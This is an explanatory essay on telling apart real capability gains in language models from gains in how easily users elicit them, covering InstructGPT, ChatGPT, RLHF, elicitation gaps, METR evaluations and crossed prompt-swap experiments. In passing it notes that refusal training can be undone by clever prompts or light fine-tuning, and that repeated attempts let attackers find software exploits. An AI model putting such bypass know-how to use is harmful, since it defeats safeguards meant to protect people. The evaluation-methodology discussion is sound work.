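# Separating gains in a language model's capability from gains in how easily users can elicit it

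## What changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT?

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues the text a user types. How useful its answers are depends partly on its capability, meaning what it can reliably do under stated conditions, and partly on elicitation, the work of getting it to do it. A new release can improve either one. It may handle tasks that its predecessor could not handle however a user went about it, or it may make existing abilities easier to reach, so that a plain question now gets what used to take skilful wording and several tries. Both changes look much the same to a user, who sees better answers.

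Separating gains in capability from gains in ease of use helps show how fast the technology is advancing and what more skilled users might do with a model that is already available. If a product succeeded because it made the model's abilities easier to use, the model was already more capable than most people believed, and the technology improved less than the change in public impressions suggests.

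ChatGPT brought this question to wide attention, although most of its technology was not new, as several of the people who built it said. OpenAI released the chatbot free of charge on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account of the launch that Willison (2023) posted. OpenAI's president announced a million users within five days.

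### From predicting text to following instructions

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage in making a language model. The developer feeds the model hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next one. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine which output follows from which input. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

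OpenAI notes on the catalogue page for *davinci-002*, a later base model, that it has not trained such models to follow instructions. Given a question as its prompt (the text a user supplies), a base model may answer it or may add four more questions. Both continuations are plausible, because lists of questions are common on the web. Experienced users worked around this with few-shot prompts, which put a few worked examples before the request so that the answer they wanted was the most likely continuation.

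Developers can instead change the weights by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen material. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several of the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers measure the effects of these methods by comparing models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

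### The InstructGPT experiment

OpenAI offered GPT-3 to software developers through an API, which let their own programs send it prompts. In January 2022 OpenAI replaced GPT-3 as the API's default with InstructGPT, a family of fine-tuned models that had been in testing there for more than a year. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3.

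About 40 contractors did the labelling. They first wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts, which came from the API's customers and from the contractors themselves, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate these. For 33,000 prompts, labellers then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training fits these numbers so that

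P(a labeller prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance that a person would choose A. In the last step the fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and the team adjusted the weights towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that imitated the demonstrations.

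Labellers then compared the models on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, plus or minus three percentage points. They also preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so the result does not just reflect the tastes of the people who trained the model.

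A bare instruction is a poor prompt for a base model, so Ouyang and colleagues also ran GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix meant to put it into an instruction-following mode. The large InstructGPT was still preferred, but its win rate fell from 85% to 71%. The prefix changed no weights, yet it removed 14 of the 35 points by which InstructGPT had beaten an even split. Part of GPT-3's deficit therefore came from how it was prompted. Win rates do not add up neatly, so this does not mean that prompting accounted for 40% of the gain. The comparison also does not show how much more a better prefix would have recovered.

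These preferences do not measure capability, because each is a judgement between two pieces of text. A labeller may choose an answer because it is correct, but also because it kept to the two paragraphs requested, struck a suitable tone for a customer assistant, or was longer. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) acknowledged that its trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive. GPT-3 also loses comparisons when it could have produced a good answer but its output went off topic. Most of the specific advantages that Ouyang and colleagues recorded are of this sort. InstructGPT more often attempted the right task and followed explicit constraints. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Whether this greater reliability counts as new capability depends on how one defines the word.

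RLHF on its own lowered scores on several public benchmarks that judge answers against a fixed standard, a loss that OpenAI called an "alignment tax" (alignment being the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). Mixing some of the original pretraining data back in recovered most of the loss and raised InstructGPT above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, DROP and SQuADv2. Most of the tuned models improved on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Labellers had preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter tuned model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but on TruthfulQA it did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of its own size.

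### The argument that fine-tuning "unlocks"

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, offered one way of thinking about fine-tuning that has shaped the discussion ever since. On this view, fine-tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to bring out through prompts alone. The reason given was that fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so it had limited room to teach the model anything new.

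Ouyang and colleagues report training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, about 0.1% of the pretraining compute, and training the RLHF model took 60, about 1.6%.

InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both were rare in its fine-tuning data. Its knowledge of code and other languages must therefore have come almost entirely from pretraining, while fine-tuning taught it to apply that knowledge on request. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of academic tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples. Labellers rated the resulting models roughly level with GPT-3 given a good prompt, and below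 the model trained only to imitate 13,000 demonstrations. How closely the examples resembled customers' requests mattered more than how many there were.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that little training adds little new capability. This is a plausible assumption about how models learn, and researchers have since tested it. The argument also has a limited scope, which people later often overlooked. The 2% figure compares fine-tuning with the pretraining of GPT-3, so it covers only the step from GPT-3 to the paper's InstructGPT. By the time ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI had also replaced the base model.

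### A new base model

ChatGPT is a fine-tuned model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. In the week after the launch, AIwire (2022) reported that OpenAI had not previously announced the series, which the company described as trained on a blend of text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. OpenAI says ChatGPT's underlying model finished training in early 2022. By the time ChatGPT launched, customers had been using related models for months without being told they were GPT-3.5. The API model text-davinci-001 is a tuned GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 is a tuned GPT-3.5, though their names look like two versions of the same model.

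The best contemporary attempt to work out how these models are related came from outside OpenAI. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), in a post also circulated as *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), traced text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT to a common ancestor, code-davinci-002. They judged it highly likely that code-davinci-002 did not descend from the 2020 GPT-3. Its training data ran to 2021, whereas GPT-3's web text stopped in 2019. It also accepted prompts at least twice as long, a capacity that is hard to add to a model of GPT-3's design after training.

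Fu and colleagues then asked whether later training had unlocked or injected each ability. They agreed with OpenAI that it had unlocked instruction following, also because OpenAI reported only 77,000 instruction examples, far less data than pretraining used. The original GPT-3 could not reason step by step, and text-davinci-001, which had instruction tuning but presumably no special training on code, did it badly. Models trained on a lot of code, including Google's PaLM and code-davinci-002, did it much better. Fu and colleagues therefore suspected that code had given models the ability during pretraining, though they had only a correlation and "no hard evidence" that code was the cause. They proposed a cleaner test, comparing three models of similar size that differed mainly in whether they had code training or instruction tuning, but nobody had yet run it.

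If Fu and colleagues were right, the move from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 brought a real gain in capability, and the later fine-tuning may have reduced capability, since code-davinci-002 beat its fine-tuned descendants on many benchmarks. They call code-davinci-002 the base model of the series, but they also think OpenAI had very likely already tuned it on instructions. If so, the series has no model from before instruction tuning to use as a baseline.

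OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that people had rated highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, came out within days of ChatGPT and used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead, according to a post by the data company Scale cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. For ChatGPT, OpenAI hired trainers to write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and mixed these with the InstructGPT data converted to dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from real chats with the bot.

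| Release | Base model | Further training | How people reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-3: text up to 2019 | None | API for developers |
| InstructGPT (January 2022) | GPT-3 | Demonstrations, then RLHF, on written instructions | API, as the default |
| text-davinci-002 (by mid-2022) | GPT-3.5: text and code up to 2021 | Demonstrations and highly rated outputs | API |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | GPT-3.5 | RLHF | API |
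| ChatGPT (November 2022) | GPT-3.5 | RLHF, with new dialogue data | Free chat page on the web |

### What people made of it

The best-known testimony comes from interviews in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), published in MIT Technology Review. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that raw capabilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially between the models, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, called it "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously" and said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said the team had not wanted to oversell it, but that the conversational data had a big positive effect.

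Leike and Schulman were well informed and were playing down their own product, which makes them easier to believe. But Leike's "almost a year" goes back only to early 2022, when the GPT-3.5 models arrived. He and Schulman were comparing ChatGPT with closely related models, so their remarks don't tell us how much GPT-3.5 had improved on the GPT-3 of 2020. Heaven's article makes this comparison less clear by describing InstructGPT as a version of GPT-3.5, whereas Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI also used the name InstructGPT for text-davinci-002.

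The same confusion was common outside the company. Five days after the launch, Leong (2022), in *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT?*, asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum whether they now expected advanced AI sooner. Peter Wildeford replied that, as he understood it, GPT-3 could already do almost everything ChatGPT did, especially after InstructGPT, and "it just took more intentional wrangling". Another member, ThomasW, objected that the model had changed as well. He had tested text-davinci-003, which he believed was essentially ChatGPT, on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, and it scored a bit better than text-davinci-002. A third member then inspected the data his browser exchanged with the ChatGPT site and found the label "text-davinci-002-render". ThomasW conceded that he was no longer sure, and a week after the launch the participants still could not establish which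 model they were debating.

Hands-on trials did little to settle the question either. In the discussion under *Updating my AI timelines*, a post by Matthew Barnett, one reader asked whether ChatGPT was progress over GPT-3 or only a tool for discovering what good prompt writers could already get. Barnett answered that it had shown him GPT-3 was stronger than he had thought. When he had tried to get dialogue out of the earlier models, the replies had often been incoherent. Another participant had come to the opposite view after asking the models whether a window that shattered when two people threw rocks at it at the same moment would still have shattered if one of them had not thrown. By his count, text-davinci-002 gave nonsense half the time, while ChatGPT answered well. In a later trial in the same thread, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both solved the rock puzzle and both failed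 a similar one about a slow policeman. Adding "Let us think" to the rock puzzle, which was meant to help, made text-davinci-002 fail it. With two attempts per prompt and results that changed when three words were added, nobody could tell a missing ability from an unlucky phrasing. ChatGPT was also sensitive to phrasing. OpenAI warned at launch that it might claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly after a slight rewording.

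RLHF was not the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, as the table shows, but in early 2023 some alignment researchers argued that it roughly was, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. A researcher who had worked on InstructGPT disagreed. He thought that RLHF had added only modestly to supervised fine-tuning, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He gave more weight to the decision to train the model as an assistant for ordinary users, to the easy public access, and to the public's not having kept up with progress since GPT-3. The other side replied that such dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave finer control over the controversial outputs that had plagued earlier chatbots. Neither side could test its claims, because there was no version of ChatGPT with the same base model and web page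 but without RLHF.

The same difficulty affects every attempt to divide up the credit. Only one step in the table, from GPT-3 to the InstructGPT model described in the paper, changes a single ingredient under controlled conditions, and its main result is that human raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs. Between InstructGPT and text-davinci-002, both the base model and the fine-tuning method changed. ChatGPT then added dialogue data, a chat window and free access on the same day. The chat window and free access changed who used the model and how many of those users' best results other people saw, but they didn't change the weights.

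Separating the effects of the base model, the dialogue training and the free chat page would require testing other combinations of them, such as the 2020 GPT-3 with ChatGPT's dialogue training, or an untuned GPT-3.5 on the same free page. OpenAI's launch post included no such comparison and no benchmark scores. Outsiders could not easily run standard benchmarks themselves, because in December 2022 ChatGPT was not available through the API and they had to use the chat page.

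## What does it mean for a model to have a capability it does not show?

OpenAI's claim that fine-tuning "unlocked" abilities in GPT-3 makes sense only if a model can have a capability that its ordinary output does not reveal. Linguists and psychologists have long made a similar distinction in people between competence, what a person is able to do, and performance, what the person does on a given occasion. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bilingual speaker who normally speaks one language but remains competent in the other.

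Poor performance is hard to interpret, because a test may require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. Infants of six to nine months cannot yet talk, but they look towards objects that adults name, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Developmental psychologists call such extra requirements task demands.

### Task demands in small models

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for the same effect in 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tested each ability in a more demanding and a less demanding way. For reasoning puzzles, they either had the model write out the answer or checked which of several listed answers it gave the highest probability. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it gave the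 two sentences.

The same model generally scored higher on the less demanding tests. The difference shrank as models grew, and this trend was statistically significant on three of the four tasks, though the Pythia models did not follow it. The less demanding tests also detected abilities at earlier checkpoints in one model's training. A small model's failure is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than a large model's failure on the same test.

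Making a test less demanding can also make it easier to pass without the skills being tested. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability for AI evaluation, describes a model from psychometrics (the study of how to measure abilities) that shows why. In this model, a test-taker with all the skills a question needs still gets it wrong with probability *s*, and one without them gets it right with probability *g*. Task demands raise *s*. A list of answers to choose from lowers *s* but raises *g*. For example, one of Hu and Frank's puzzles gives the combined price of a chair and a coat and has a tempting wrong answer. On puzzles like this, a forced choice between the correct answer and the tempting one counted small models as successful because they rated the correct answer slightly higher, even though they rated other answers much higher than both.

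### Harding and Sharadin's conditional account

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it tried. Philosophers had already developed this definition for human abilities, and Harding and Sharadin arrive at it by criticizing simpler ones. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the same definition.

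A single success is not enough to show that a model has a capability. A hypothetical program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, could by luck produce any answer a language model produces, but hardly anyone would say it can do arithmetic. Reliable success under some prompt is not enough either. If a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct reply is no evidence that the model can add. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers raises the same problem on a larger scale.

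Under one definition, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds when it attempts the task under some set of background conditions, such as a given prompt format and sampling settings. An output counts as an attempt if the best explanation for it is that the model was attempting that task. To check for an attempt, the evaluator varies the input. In an addition problem, for example, changing 23 to 24 should change the output, but writing "plus" instead of the plus sign should not. The evaluator discards outputs that fail this check and counts successes among the rest.

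A model can "try" in this sense without wanting anything, so the word also applies to base models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Embers of autoregression* that we should understand language models through the problem they were trained to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. When GPT-3 follows a question with four more questions, the best explanation is that it is continuing a list. On the conditional account, GPT-3 was not trying to answer, so an evaluator cannot infer from this output whether it could have. Harding and Sharadin describe a few-shot prompt as a way of getting the model to try, and they think RLHF mostly changes how often a model tries. A model tuned to refuse requests for hate speech can still write it, since clever prompts or a little further tuning bring the behaviour back.

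The check for attempts cannot distinguish an erratic attempt from no attempt. A model that is bad at long multiplication may give a different wrong answer each time the wording changes. The evaluator would then discard those answers, keep the easy problems on which the model is consistent and usually right, and so overstate its ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that a result means less when the model attempts only a narrow range of questions. They also suggest reporting how often a model makes an attempt, which would at least expose the problem.

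They raise another difficulty themselves. Suppose RLHF worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. They suggest considering only actions that are practically available to the model, and measuring availability by how probable the relevant outputs are. What a model can do then depends on how likely certain outputs are and under what conditions.

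### Scores, gaps and budgets

A score should include those conditions. Let S(M, e, b) be the score of model M with elicitation method e and budget b. The method covers prompts, tools, sampling and any scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. The budget can be a number of attempts or tokens, or a sum of money. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim without its elicitation method is a claim about one test configuration. Such claims are common. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models that they audited disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on.

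Let S₀ be a model's score in ordinary use and S\* the best score that any method tried achieves within the budget. The elicitation gap is G = S\* − S₀. When a new model replaces an old one, it follows that

change in S₀ = change in S\* − change in G.

Suppose the old model scores 40% in ordinary use and 70% with the best elicitation, and the new one scores 65% in ordinary use. Users see a 25-point improvement whatever the new model's best score is. If that score is also 70%, the gap between ordinary use and best elicitation has shrunk from 30 points to 5, and users have gained only easier access to the same capability. If it is 95%, the gap is still 30 points and the whole improvement is a gain in capability. These best scores are only the highest found so far, since someone may yet find a better elicitation method.

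METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do autonomously, measured these quantities for GPT-4 by running several agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or building a small web service, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task. In the same simple scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of tasks and OpenAI's fine-tuned version of June 2023 on 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts and a reward model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

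The step from 5% to 30% either closed a gap or raised the best score, depending on whether OpenAI's fine-tuning counts as elicitation. If only prompting counts, the base model's best score was 5% and the fine-tuning added capability. If fine-tuning counts too, the base model had a gap of at least 25 points. Either way, the 5% is probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt.

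Definitions of a latent capability vary. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Steering means altering a model's internal activations as it runs. It can reveal a capability that prompting misses, as Park and colleagues found with small image generators. They trained these on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which were not in the training data. For a period during training, the normal request failed, but directly changing the internal representation produced the right picture. These were toy models, but the result suggests that a failed prompt is not enough to show that a capability is absent.

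Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a different model from the original, but they accept fine-tuning that takes very little compute as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of compute needed could measure how hard the ability is to reach. METR's (2024) guidelines for evaluators go further and treat light fine-tuning as a normal part of elicitation. METR calls a failure "spurious" if a bug fix, a better scaffold or a little training would remove it across almost all tasks. Examples are refusals and failures caused by a prompt that cuts off the instructions. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept is a "real" failure, because it has no obvious fix. METR describes these categories as reasoned guesses that it had not tested experimentally.

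The methods for S\* should depend on who has access to the model. They should include light training for anyone who can download or steal the weights, since that person can fine-tune them, but not for a customer who can reach the model only through a web page.

### Why nonzero probability is too weak a test

Saying that a base model already has a capability should require more than a nonzero probability of the right output. A language model's last step converts its scores into probabilities that are all above zero, so every possible text has some chance of appearing. The same is true of a model that picks each token uniformly at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that model produces any particular 100-token answer about once in 10^470 attempts. If any nonzero probability were enough, every model would already have every capability that text can express, and training could never add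 one.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a finite budget. The paper classes training as elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and as creation if it changes the set.

| Behaviour | How often the base model produces it | What it takes to make it reliable |
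|---|---|---|
| Stable | Regularly, in ordinary sampling | Training on examples or preferences, as for format and style |
| Rare | Now and then, over many attempts | Training or selection that favours the rare successes |
| Behind a barrier | Hardly ever, because many unlikely steps must succeed in a row | A different way of building attempts, such as search that keeps good partial solutions |
| Out of reach | Never | New information, new tools or a stronger base model |

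People most easily mistake eliciting a capability for creating one when the model rarely showed it before training. If the base model solves a problem occasionally and training makes it do so every time, the benchmark score jumps even though the model could already solve the problem. Whether reasoning models improved in this way is an empirical question that cannot be settled from the jump in score alone.

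An example illustrates how a barrier differs from mere rarity. If a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million. If a checker can inspect every step and let the model redo only the wrong ones, the model needs about 40 single-step tries to finish the proof. The weights are the same in both cases. Li and Liu place barrier-crossing near the boundary of accessible support, because the search changes how the model generates its attempts. An evaluator who counts scaffolds as elicitation would say the model could do the proof all along, given a checker.

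The last row is also less sharp than it looks. Li and Liu define it as the limit where the base model gives the behaviour a probability of exactly zero, which they note a language model rarely does. In practice, "out of reach" has to mean too improbable for any compute budget that anyone will use. They say that the regimes depend on the base model, the sampling method, how answers are judged and the compute budget, and they do not claim that there is one correct way to estimate accessible support.

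### One success in 200 attempts

Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of finding a certain flaw in a program on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success is 63% in 200 attempts and 95% in 600. If having the capability means finding the flaw reliably, and "reliably" means 95% of the time, the model has the capability with 600 attempts but not with one.

The larger budget helps only someone who can recognise the right answer. For a software flaw, running each proposed exploit may be enough to show which ones work. For a medical question with no such check, 600 attempts would leave the user with about three good answers among 597 bad ones. Measuring the rate precisely also takes many attempts. An evaluator who saw one success in 200 attempts could conclude only that the true rate is probably between one in 8,000 and one in 36.

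Having a capability is then a matter of degree. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as impossible for a model if the probability of success is below a threshold close to zero, and as one the model can reliably do if the probability is above a second, higher threshold. Nothing about the model determines where the higher threshold should go, and for most choices the flaw-finding example falls between the two. The distinction is still useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares abilities with dispositions such as fragility, which also come in degrees. Most things break if someone hits them hard enough, but anyone packing them for shipping still needs to know how much force they can take.

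The elicitation gap helps forecasters estimate how much improvement is left, because closing it can raise ordinary scores only as far as S\*. In the earlier example, the new model with a best score of 70% has 5 points left to gain from easier access. A forecaster who attributed its 25-point improvement to growing capability would expect too much of the next release. METR makes the related point that measuring the effect of elicitation allows rough predictions of what later post-training will add.

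For safety, the relevant budget is that of whoever might misuse the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends careful elicitation to help evaluators avoid underestimating models. METR's guidelines note that many users will try many approaches on a widely deployed model. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises evaluators to allow many attempts where the threat would involve them, as in coding. An attacker who can run 600 attempts overnight and test each one can put the flaw-finding model to use, even though an evaluator who tried it once would almost certainly have recorded a failure.

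## How much of a gain comes from the model and how much from its users?

An elicitation gap depends on who writes the prompts. People write differently for a new model, so results before and after a release differ because both the model and the prompts have changed. Researchers can separate the two effects with a crossed design, in which they run the prompts people wrote for each model on both models.

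### Swapping prompts between models

A crossed design produces four average scores. Here is an invented example, with scores out of 100:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for the old model | 40 | 50 |
| Prompts written for the new model | 42 | 60 |

The split of a gain between the model and its users can depend on which is changed first in the calculation, and both orders are valid. In one example, users' scores rose from 40 to 60. Swapping the model first raises the score from 40 to 50, and swapping the prompts then raises it to 60, so each contributes 10 points. Swapping the prompts first raises the score only from 40 to 42, and the new model then raises it to 60, so the prompts contribute 2 points and the model 18.

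They disagree about 8 points, which statisticians call the interaction. In the earlier notation, with e as the prompts and 0 and 1 for old and new,

interaction = S(M₁, e₁) − S(M₁, e₀) − S(M₀, e₁) + S(M₀, e₀) = 60 − 50 − 42 + 40 = 8.

The new model alone adds 10 points, the new prompts alone add 2, and the other 8 appear only when both change. This could happen if the new prompts contained a lot of detail that only the new model could use. Reverting either change loses all 8 points, so there is no reason in the data to credit them to one rather than the other. The Shapley value from game theory averages what each change adds when it is made first and when it is made second. This gives the model 14 points and the prompts 6, but splitting the 8 points equally is only a convention.

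It is more useful to choose the order that fits the decision. A company that plans to switch models and keep its stored prompts can expect a gain of 10 points. The 2 points are more relevant to someone who wants to know whether the old model's users were writing poor prompts. Readers can make either comparison if a study publishes all four scores, but not if it publishes only a single percentage, which depends on the order used to calculate it.

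The sign of the interaction also helps show what kind of gain occurred. If an upgrade only makes existing abilities easier to reach, skilful prompts should already work well on the old model and add little on the new one. For example, scores of 40 and 58 on the old model and 58 and 60 on the new one give an interaction of −16. Similarly, the few-shot prefix gave GPT-3 part of the improvement seen in InstructGPT. A positive interaction suggests that the new model can follow instructions that the old one could not. It doesn't prove this, because people adapt to the model they are using, and prompts that suit the new model may work badly on the old one. The 42 in the example therefore can't be taken as the old model's best score. Finding that score would require prompting methods designed for the old model.

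### From DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, ran a crossed experiment on two of OpenAI's text-to-image models. They did not test language models, so their percentages cannot be applied to ChatGPT.

In December 2023 the researchers recruited 2,059 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the 1,893 who completed the task properly. Each participant saw one of 15 target images, such as a photograph of a masked woman holding a basket of groceries, and had 25 minutes to reproduce it by writing at least ten prompts. The researchers randomly assigned participants DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, without telling them which. The models processed each prompt independently of earlier ones. Participants earned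 $4, plus an $8 bonus if their best image was among the top fifth.

The team scored the images with CLIP, a neural network that converts a picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. The score was the cosine similarity between the target's list and the attempt's, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The same prompt gives a different picture each time, so they generated ten images per prompt and averaged the scores.

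People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer. The share of nouns and adjectives was about the same in both groups, so the extra words probably added description rather than padding.

Several weeks later, the team ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. They also generated new images for the original pairings, in case OpenAI had changed the models in the meantime. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3. This difference, which Jahani and colleagues call the model effect, is 51% of the total gain. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored 0.0079 higher on that model than the older prompts did, and this prompting effect is another 48%. The shares do not add up to exactly 100% because the team estimated the effects separately. On DALL-E 2, however, the newer prompts scored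 only 0.0020 higher than the older ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The finding that users' adaptation accounts for about half of the gain depends on swapping the model first. Swapping the prompts first attributes 12% of the gain to the prompts and 88% to the model. The interaction between model and prompts is about 0.006, more than a third of the total gain. The estimate of one half is also imprecise. The p-value for the prompting effect is 0.024, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.001 to 0.015. If the total gain is treated as fixed, the prompts' share could be anywhere from under a tenth to about nine-tenths.

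The paper's theory does not explain why people wrote more for the better model. It sets quality at Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort spent on prompts, and it assumes that people stop when the improvement is no longer worth the extra effort. If effort is only a small burden, as the paper assumes, the formula implies that users of a better model should put in less of it, because they get close to the maximum quality sooner, but participants wrote longer prompts. The measured split does not rely on this theory, but predicting the split for another upgrade will require a better one.

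The third group tested whether software could adapt prompts for users. By default, OpenAI's service had GPT-4 rewrite every prompt, usually by adding detail, before passing it to DALL-E 3. Participants did not know about this. The rewriting removed 58% of the gain over DALL-E 2, with a confidence interval of 40% to 76%. The added details may make a picture more attractive, but they hinder someone trying to copy one exactly. The team could not switch the feature off for the comparison group, so it added an instruction to leave the text alone. GPT-4 still altered 59% of that group's prompts, though more lightly, according to the appendix of an earlier version of the paper by Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025). DALL-E 3 might therefore have done even better with the participants' exact words.

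In a second experiment in the summer of 2025, 1,857 participants designed logos from short briefs, with no target to match. The team used GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, to judge nearly 21 million pairs of logos, then converted the judgments into scores much as OpenAI's reward model had converted labellers' rankings.

| | Copying an image | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain, in each task's own units | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
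| Model swapped first: model's share, prompts' share | 51%, 48% | 92.7%, 7.2% |
| Prompts swapped first: model's share, prompts' share | 88%, 12% | 102%, −2% |

For logos, the order hardly matters. Participants again wrote prompts about a quarter longer for DALL-E 3, but the longer prompts helped little on either model, and GPT-4's rewriting did no measurable harm. The judge's scores may reflect a general polish that DALL-E 3 gives its images whatever the prompt. Human judges also compared about 19,000 pairs, but they disagreed too often about which logo was better for their ratings to serve as a standard.

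The model's and users' shares of the gain thus differed greatly between two tasks, even though the upgrade was the same. The image-copying figures are more informative about work with a definite right answer, such as extracting data or fixing a program, but they come from one pair of image models and less than half an hour of practice.

### The matching experiment for ChatGPT

Jahani and colleagues leave text generation to future research. A version of their experiment for ChatGPT would randomly assign people to ChatGPT or to text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model that preceded it, through identical chat pages. Everyone would work on tasks with checkable answers and have several attempts at each. The researchers would run every prompt on both models several times, and graders would mark the answers without knowing which model or group they came from. Adding the 2020 GPT-3 as a third model would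 show how much of the gain came with GPT-3.5.

In December 2022, the older models' users were mostly developers, while ChatGPT's were the general public. Random assignment would make the two groups of users alike. To also measure the effect of the difference between developers and the public, the researchers would have to recruit both kinds of people and split each kind between the two models. This would produce four sets of prompts. Running each set on both models would give eight average scores, with more interactions to interpret.

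Conversations are harder to replay on another model because a user's second message usually responds to the first reply. For example, "make the second paragraph shorter" is useless if the other model wrote only one paragraph. The image experiment avoided this problem by using models without memory. A text experiment could replay only opening messages, or ask people to put everything into one prompt, but it would then miss whatever users gained by correcting ChatGPT as they went along.

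Records of real conversations suggest that people change their prompts when a language model improves. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users of a public chatbot that offered GPT-3.5 and later added GPT-4. They separated the wording of each request from its subject, so that "could you please write" counted as the same expression whether an essay or an email followed. Most people settled into a small set of expressions within a few sessions, and expressions they used early on were 5 to 50 times more likely to recur. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 led users to experiment again.

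Zhu and colleagues note that such data cannot establish causes. People chose when to switch, and some may have switched because they had a new kind of task, which would also change their wording. The analysis covers opening prompts and does not measure whether the new wording got better answers. But if habits form this quickly, a comparison made in the first days after a release will include many people who still use prompts they learned on the old model, and will understate what the new one can do for them.

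### When capability does not reach the user

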